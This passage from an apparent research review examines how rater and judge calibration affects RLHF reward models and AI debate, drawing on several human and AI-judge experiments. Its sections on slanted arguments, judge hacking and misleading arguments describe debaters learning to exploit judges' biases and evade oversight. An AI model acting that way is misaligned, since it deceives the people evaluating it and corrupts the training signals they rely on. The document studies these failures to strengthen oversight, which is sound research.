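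Leng and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, Horter and colleagues, and Raj did not test whether calibrated raters reduce the bias. There is reason to think they could, but only if the developer uses the confidence they state. Suppose that raters can't tell which of two answers is right and choose the more assertive one 70% of the time. Training on their choices alone would produce a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of assertiveness. If the raters know they are almost guessing and state 55% confidence in each choice, the average soft label for the assertive answer is 52%, and the gap falls to 0.08. Raters who believe that assertive answers are more often right would still pass on the bias.

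### The objection from minority values

Methods that discount unreliable raters can also discount people who want something different. Suppose 80% of raters prefer blunt answers and 20% prefer gentle ones. A method such as RE-PO may learn that blunt answers are correct and treat every vote for a gentle one as a probable error. If the estimated reliability of the raters who chose gentle answers falls to 60%, their choices start to count as evidence for blunt ones, as in the earlier example. Shrinking creates a milder form of this problem. Raj warns that people from underrepresented groups may have fewer ratings, so PEBS could move them closer to the average than it moves others, and recommends checking how it affects them.

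Horter and colleagues recognize that letting an AI system decide what people truly prefer risks paternalism. They defend their method by saying that it applies only to errors psychologists have long studied. That defence is reasonable for mistakes in probability but would not justify overriding someone's taste.

Whether a developer may discount a rater depends on why the developer asked that person. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles:

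- **Extension:** raters apply the designers' own views to new cases, so the designers can select people who agree with them and overrule any mistakes.
- **Evidence:** raters help to establish facts, including facts about what a community thinks.
- **Authority:** raters have a right to help decide how the system behaves because they represent the wider population.

Selecting raters for accuracy and calibration makes sense when they provide evidence about facts, such as whether a medical claim is true. Coyne argues that when the aim is to learn what a community thinks, raters need no special qualifications but must together form a representative sample. Representativeness matters even more when raters have authority, and low agreement with others is then no reason to exclude anyone. Coyne recommends separating the different questions in a rating task and handling each according to the role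 raters should play in answering it.

Another reply to the objection is to model the full spread of preferences, but a soft label is not enough for this. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a soft label of 60% gives that answer a reward 0.41 higher than the other's, which correctly records the split. But an AI system trained to maximize reward will tend to give everyone the majority's answer.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore train several reward functions and give each a weight. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that the total weight of the functions favouring an answer equals the share of people who prefer it. For the 60–40 split, functions with 60% of the weight would favour one answer and the rest would favour the other. A developer can then use each function to train a separate AI system. The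 developer could show users answers from all of these systems, let users choose one, or pick a system at random according to the weights.

The method needs only the share of people who prefer each answer, not their identities or groups. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward functions can come close to the true shares, though finding a perfect match is computationally hard. In their experiments, a practical version of the method had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function that always picks one answer over the other.

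A small set may still leave out very small minorities. Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove functions that disagree strongly with the population without losing much calibration. Removing them could exclude dangerous views, but also legitimate ones that few people hold.

*Judging with Confidence* trains an AI rater to predict the share of people who prefer each answer. A rater trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each predicted the shares better than one trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The training method may explain part of the difference, because the first rater learned through rewards based on the Brier score and the second learned directly from the shares. The labels came from Google's Gemini playing different personas, and real people may disagree in other ways.

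Modelling the spread of raters' opinions works well for questions of taste but can preserve factual errors. If 30% of raters believe a false medical claim, a pairwise calibrated set of reward functions would give 30% of its weight to functions that favour the claim. A developer can avoid this by using pairwise calibration only for questions of preference.

### Choosing raters by calibration or by accuracy

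None of these studies compared reward models trained on raters chosen for calibration with ones trained on raters chosen for accuracy. The closest is the blood cell experiment, in which researchers corrected workers' probabilities before training image-recognition networks. But the researchers did not select the workers by calibration, and the networks identified cells instead of scoring an AI system's answers.

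A direct test could start with a large pool of raters who have all answered the same gold items. Researchers would form one group from the most accurate raters and another from the best calibrated. Because calibration alone does not identify useful raters, they should add a third group of raters whose confidence best separates their right answers from their wrong ones. All three groups would judge the same new pairs of answers. The researchers would then train separate reward models on each group's plain choices, stated probabilities and corrected probabilities, and test the models on pairs for which experts had settled which answer was better.

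If the Bradley-Terry calculations hold in practice, the most accurate raters should produce the best reward model from choices alone. If raters also state probabilities, the calibrated group could gain an advantage, but correcting everyone's probabilities should remove most of it. The third group would then have the best chance of beating the most accurate raters, because a formula cannot reproduce that group's ability to recognize doubtful answers.

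The differences might be small. A reward model that is right on 70% of 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a difference of 2 points would probably take several thousand pairs. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several separate groups of raters, since one unusually good or bad group could decide the result. They could include pairs in which the wrong answer sounds more confident, to test whether choosing raters by calibration also makes reward models less biased towards confident answers.

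## Judges of debates

A developer who trains AI systems to debate can set each debater's reward to the probability the judge gives its side. The judge's overconfidence then directly affects training, because it changes the size of the rewards. When a rater only picks the better of two answers, the rater's confidence doesn't affect the reward.

### How a stated probability becomes a reward

The simplest rule gives each debater a reward equal to the probability that the judge assigns to that debater's answer. If the judge ends up 80% sure of one answer, its debater gets 0.8 and the opponent gets 0.2. Call the debater who argues for the right answer the honest debater. If a judge is right with probability a and always states confidence s, the honest debater gets s when the judge is right and 1 − s when the judge is wrong. This gives

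- average reward = 0.5 + 2(a − 0.5)(s − 0.5)
- standard deviation = (2s − 1)√(a(1 − a))

A reward of 0.5 favours neither side, so the signal is the amount by which the average exceeds 0.5. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives the ratio of signal to noise:

ratio = (a − 0.5)/√(a(1 − a))

The judge's confidence cancels out of the ratio. If the judge is right 70% of the time, the ratio is 0.44 whether the judge reports 70% or 99% confidence every time. In both cases, it takes about 21 debates for the average reward to be two standard errors above 0.5. A developer with only one such judge could remove the effect of overconfidence by rescaling the rewards.

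Overconfidence does harm when a developer mixes rewards from several judges. The honest debater's average reward is 0.58 from the judge who says 70% and 0.696 from the judge who says 99%. Measured from 0.5, the signals are 0.08 and 0.196, so the overconfident judge affects training 2.45 times as much despite knowing no more. The overconfident judge also has more influence than a calibrated judge who is right 90% of the time, although log-odds weighting would give the overconfident judge less than half the calibrated judge's weight.

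Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The table compares a logarithmic reward with the linear one, but uses natural logarithms, which differ only in scale. In base 2, the honest debater's averages would be −0.88 and −2.00.

| Judge who is right 70% of the time | Always says 70% | Always says 99% |
|---|---|---|
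| Linear reward: honest debater | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Linear reward: dishonest debater | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Linear reward: difference | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Logarithmic reward: honest debater | −0.61 | −1.39 |
| Logarithmic reward: dishonest debater | −0.95 | −3.23 |
| Logarithmic reward: difference | 0.34 | 1.84 |

Under the logarithmic rule, both debaters score worse with the overconfident judge, because a debater loses 4.6 points when the judge is 99% confident in the other side. The honest debater's lead grows more than fivefold, so mixing judges distorts training even more than under the linear rule.

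The logarithmic rule can also give an honest debater a reason to confuse the judge. A debater who leaves the judge at 50% scores −0.69. Making a clear case to the calibrated judge is better, scoring −0.61 on average. With the overconfident judge, a clear case averages −1.39, so the honest debater does better by keeping the judge undecided, even though this judge usually picks the right answer. Capping stated confidence at 95% would raise the −1.39 to −0.93, which is still worse than −0.69. Under the linear rule, the honest debater always does better by making a clear case to a judge who is right more than half the time.

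Correcting the judge's probabilities before calculating the reward fixes both problems, since each 99% becomes 70%. But correction can't improve the judge's discrimination, which also strengthens the reward signal. Rater B from the first section is also right 70% of the time, but states 90% confidence on half the items and 50% on the rest. With B as judge, the linear reward has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.69 instead of 0.44, because B's guesses add no noise. A judge whose confidence never varied would have to be right 78% of the time to reach the same ratio.

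### Early experiments with human judges

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, argued about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their final probabilities was 0.11 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies. Smaller samples inflate ECE more, which may explain a little of the difference.

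Judges in every condition were overconfident when they stated at least 90% confidence. In debates, they were right in 88% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence. At lower confidence, they tended to be underconfident in debates but overconfident in consultancies with human experts. They had good reasons to be careful, since a leaderboard ranked them by a proper scoring rule, the screen showed the score they would get if each answer were correct, and they learned the right answer after each debate.

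Confident errors lowered the debate judges' scores considerably. The judges averaged −0.89 on the base-2 logarithmic score, or about −0.8 without the penalty for extra rounds. They would have averaged −0.63 by stating 84% confidence every time. They could not have known that figure in advance, but a developer with gold items could use it to correct their probabilities.

On some questions, the debaters' arguments may be too complex for the judge to follow. Michael and colleagues hope that asking judges for probabilities will at least keep them from being confidently wrong on such questions, but they note that this requires well-calibrated judges. A calibrated judge would stay near 50%, so training would not reward either side much, while an overconfident judge would pick a winner anyway.

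In 33% of the debates they got wrong, judges stopped too soon, deciding after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, which left the debaters no chance to reply. Requiring one more round would prevent this without any test of calibration. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which even a perfectly calibrated judge could not have supplied.

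In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories but had AI systems debate. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a training phase. They chose them by their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations, to avoid relying on known answers. These judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two possible answers.

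The judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, and in debates they were underconfident. Khan and colleagues did not compare the calibration of the judges they kept with that of the nine they dropped, so this result doesn't show that the selection worked. The scale may also have helped, since it stopped at 95%, which ruled out the most extreme claims.

Khan and colleagues plotted a Brier score for each judge and found that judges differed less in debates than in consultancies. But each judge decided only about 23 debates. Even if all the judges were equally good, their accuracy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the plot is a poor guide to which judges are better.

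The judges' confidence was still informative. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Confidence-weighted votes among up to six judges raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Simple majority votes also helped, but less. The judges' underconfidence probably made the weighting safer, because no judge could outweigh the others by claiming near-certainty.

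### Judges with strong prior beliefs

Many more people have opinions about COVID-19 than about an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment with 68 judges, half of whom held mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical ones. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. They gave an answer and a confidence rating both before and after each debate or consultancy.

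| Accuracy before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views, but only because consultancy made their judgments worse. When a consultant argued against a right answer they had already given, only 39.5% of them kept it.

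Judges were overconfident after both, especially when their confidence was above 80%. Their Brier score after debates was 0.231, worse than the 0.210 they would have scored by stating 70.1% every time. Some of this may come from the scale, which ran from 0 to 100. Some judges rated their confidence below 40, although nobody should give their own answer to a true-or-false question less than a 50% chance, so evidently not all of them read the numbers as probabilities.

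Judges who began with a wrong answer were harder to correct if they were confident in it. Debate led 61.5% of them to the right answer when their initial confidence was below 40, but only 33.3% when it was 70 or more. The first figure is rough because few debates began with a judge that unsure, and judges may have been surest about the most misleading claims. Still, the pattern suggests that overconfidence can do harm before a debate starts, and a formula applied to the final verdict cannot undo that harm.

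### What confidence added in a larger experiment

Carro and colleagues analysed verdicts from 507 people in October 2026. Their questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and 3D printing of organs. For each question they wrote one true and one false statement. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nothing they learned from one could affect their judgement of another.

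In the basic debate condition, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 judges, 19 switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose more than in debate (from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68). A developer who saw only confidence would have concluded that consultancy was more helpful than debate.

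Debate improved judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but only to 57.6%. With 92 judges, the standard error is about 5 points, so this is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started about 10 points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues tested a further group on a related question that the debate had not covered. In that group, 58.4% were right, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate, but the difference was not significant.

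Confidence again helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Keeping only the 27.6% of judgments with a confidence of 85 or more raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%. This implies that about 56% of the discarded judgments were right. There were roughly 220 judgments in total, including those from people who later discussed their verdicts. About 60 remained after the cut, so the 75.0% has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

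Such a filter could improve training even though it discards most of the verdicts. Suppose the developer gives a reward of 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Averaged over 100 debates, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.3 if every verdict counts, but 3.0 if only the 28 most confident verdicts count. The unsure verdicts were so close to guesses that including them lowers the ratio. But, as with reward models, the filter might also remove most of the hard questions.

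Judges who were less confident before the debate improved by about 4 points more than the others. This fits the COVID-19 experiment, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

Carro and colleagues also compared a simple majority vote with a vote weighted by confidence, in 72 groups of three people who had judged the same debate. They did not recalibrate the confidence ratings.

| Groups that were right, out of 72 | Before the debate | After the debate |
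|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 (43.1%) | 45 (62.5%) |
| Weighted by confidence | 33 (45.8%) | 47 (65.3%) |

The weighted vote did best, but after the debate it was right in only two more groups than the unweighted vote. If the weights changed just two verdicts, both changes would be improvements by chance alone one time in four. The weighted vote had the same lead before the debate, and both methods were right in 14 more groups after it. The experiment therefore supports debate much more strongly than it supports confidence weights.

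Discussion made judges more confident but not measurably more accurate. In one condition, 127 people talked in small groups after giving their own verdicts. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, 105 people each exchanged arguments with two AI systems. Their confidence also rose by 5 points, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is another reason to collect each judge's probability before any discussion.

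### Whether calibrated judges resist slanted arguments

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that slanting how one side presented its case shifted 369 judges' verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. They kept only slanted debates that had changed at least one AI model's verdict, so slants in ordinary debates would probably be weaker.

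The 88 judges who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the slant may have helped them resist it. But the researchers asked about slant after the verdict, so judges may have looked for faults in the side they had already rejected. Each judge saw only one debate, far too few to measure anyone's calibration, so the experiment cannot show whether calibrated judges resist slant better.

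Calibration alone may not help. A judge might normally be right 70% of the time and always report 70% confidence. If slant shifts this judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, the judge will be right 78.6% of the time when the honest side uses it and 61.4% when the dishonest side does. If both cases are equally common, the judge's accuracy still averages 70%, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated despite being overconfident when slant favours the wrong answer.

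Lower confidence reduces the rewards for slant and for sound arguments in the same proportion, so debaters have the same relative incentive to use slant. Under the linear rule, slant earns a debater an extra 0.034 per debate from a judge who reports 70% confidence and 0.084 from one who reports 99%. To change the relative incentive, a judge would have to be less confident when an argument was slanted than when it was sound, which requires discrimination.

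Training the debaters can also make a judge's calibration out of date. Suppose a judge always states 90% confidence and is wrong only when the dishonest debater uses one misleading argument. If that argument appears in 10% of debates, the judge is perfectly calibrated. But the debaters will learn that it works, and once it appears in 40% of debates, the judge will be right only 60% of the time while still stating 90% confidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that do safety research, arguing that optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A developer would have to keep testing judges on debates between the latest debaters, and refit any correction formula each time.

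Whether judges check the arguments may matter more than how sure they are. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of AI systems, with the stronger system debating and the weaker one judging answers to programming and logic problems. Debate clearly beat consultancy in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge usually checked the critic's objections. In a pair where debate didn't help, the judge had checked the work in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but 31% in debate. In one case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed for an input of zero, and the judge rejected this with high confidence without checking the code.

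These judges were AI systems, but human judges show similar signs. Michael and colleagues found that judges had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong debate verdicts they analysed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with detective stories, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. Better judges may prefer physical evidence, so telling everyone to look for it might not help. A developer could easily test whether it does, and could also record whether candidates check claims before stating a probability.

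### Juries and errors that judges share

Using several judges removes random errors more reliably than errors the judges share. Hilton and Irving note in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Anthropic have identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate. In the model the paper describes, a human judge's answer to a question varies at random, so a developer can reduce the noise by asking the question enough times. If people tend to give the wrong answer, asking more often does not help, and the rules of the debate have to limit the damage.

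Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues on judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Voudouris and colleagues warn that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk. To see why diversity matters, suppose that judges are usually right 70% of the time, but that a misleading argument lowers this to 30% for judges susceptible to it. The judges decide independently, and the majority wins.

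| Jury | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|
| One susceptible judge | 30% |
| Five susceptible judges | 16% |
| Five judges, two of them susceptible | 58% |
| Five judges, none of them susceptible | 84% |

Adding judges with the same weakness makes the misleading argument more likely to win. With only two susceptible judges, the honest debater still wins more than half the time.

Overconfidence can undo this protection if the developer averages the judges' probabilities instead of counting votes. If all five judges state 70% confidence, the honest debater's average reward in the mixed jury is 0.52, and training still favours honesty. If the two susceptible judges state 99% instead, the reward falls to 0.47 and training favours the misleading argument. Correcting those two judges' usual overconfidence would bring the reward back to 0.52, even if the developer had never noticed the argument that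 misled them. This is a stronger reason to measure calibration than the result of Carro and colleagues' experiment, in which confidence weights got two more groups right.

Their tests with AI judges support the case for diversity, though not for larger juries. They told some judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one. Expanding a jury from three to seven judges did not significantly improve its final accuracy under any of the methods they tested. When all the judges used the same model, discussion drew them towards the majority view. In three-judge juries, lone dissenters gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, even though those with the right answer were slightly more confident.

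Mixing models and personas reversed this pattern, and discussion then raised the accuracy of seven-judge juries from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so they can't tell which helped. They did not test voting with diverse juries, and the human groups were too small and too similar in design to show whether diversity also helps people.

Even a diverse jury needs a rule for combining opinions that partly rest on the same evidence. Five judges who read the same debate see the same arguments and the same omissions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing forms of debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Showing judges separate debates on the same question might make their errors less similar, since an honest debater who misses a piece of evidence in one debate might find it in another.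 Khan and colleagues could not tell how much of the benefit of combining votes came from using separate debates and how much came from cancelling out individual judges' mistakes.

### The cost of testing debate judges

Measuring calibration takes much longer for debate judges than for most other raters. In the COVID-19 experiment, each session took about 11 minutes. At that rate, 100 gold debates would take one judge 18 hours, and testing 200 judges would take almost 3,700 hours. The same test with 30-second gold items would take 167 hours. Testing each judge on only 25 debates would be faster, but the results would be too rough for decisions about individuals.

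A developer could instead ask 200 judges to decide five gold debates each, which would take about 180 hours in total, and fit one correction formula to all 1,000 verdicts. This would take little enough work to repeat as the debaters changed. The formula would correct the group's general overconfidence but would not identify which judges are unusually overconfident, so the developer should also cap stated confidence, or count votes, to limit any one person's influence.

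Individual testing makes more sense for a small panel that will judge many debates. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, the approach behind d′ and meta-d′. The theory separates a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from a general tendency to favour one kind of answer. UK AISI lists how to weight responses among its open research problems in overseeing more capable AI systems.

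None of the experiments with human judges compared judges chosen for their calibration with judges chosen another way. The most useful judges would be those whose confidence falls when an argument is misleading. To find them, a developer would need debates where the correct answer is known and the dishonest side argues as well as it can.
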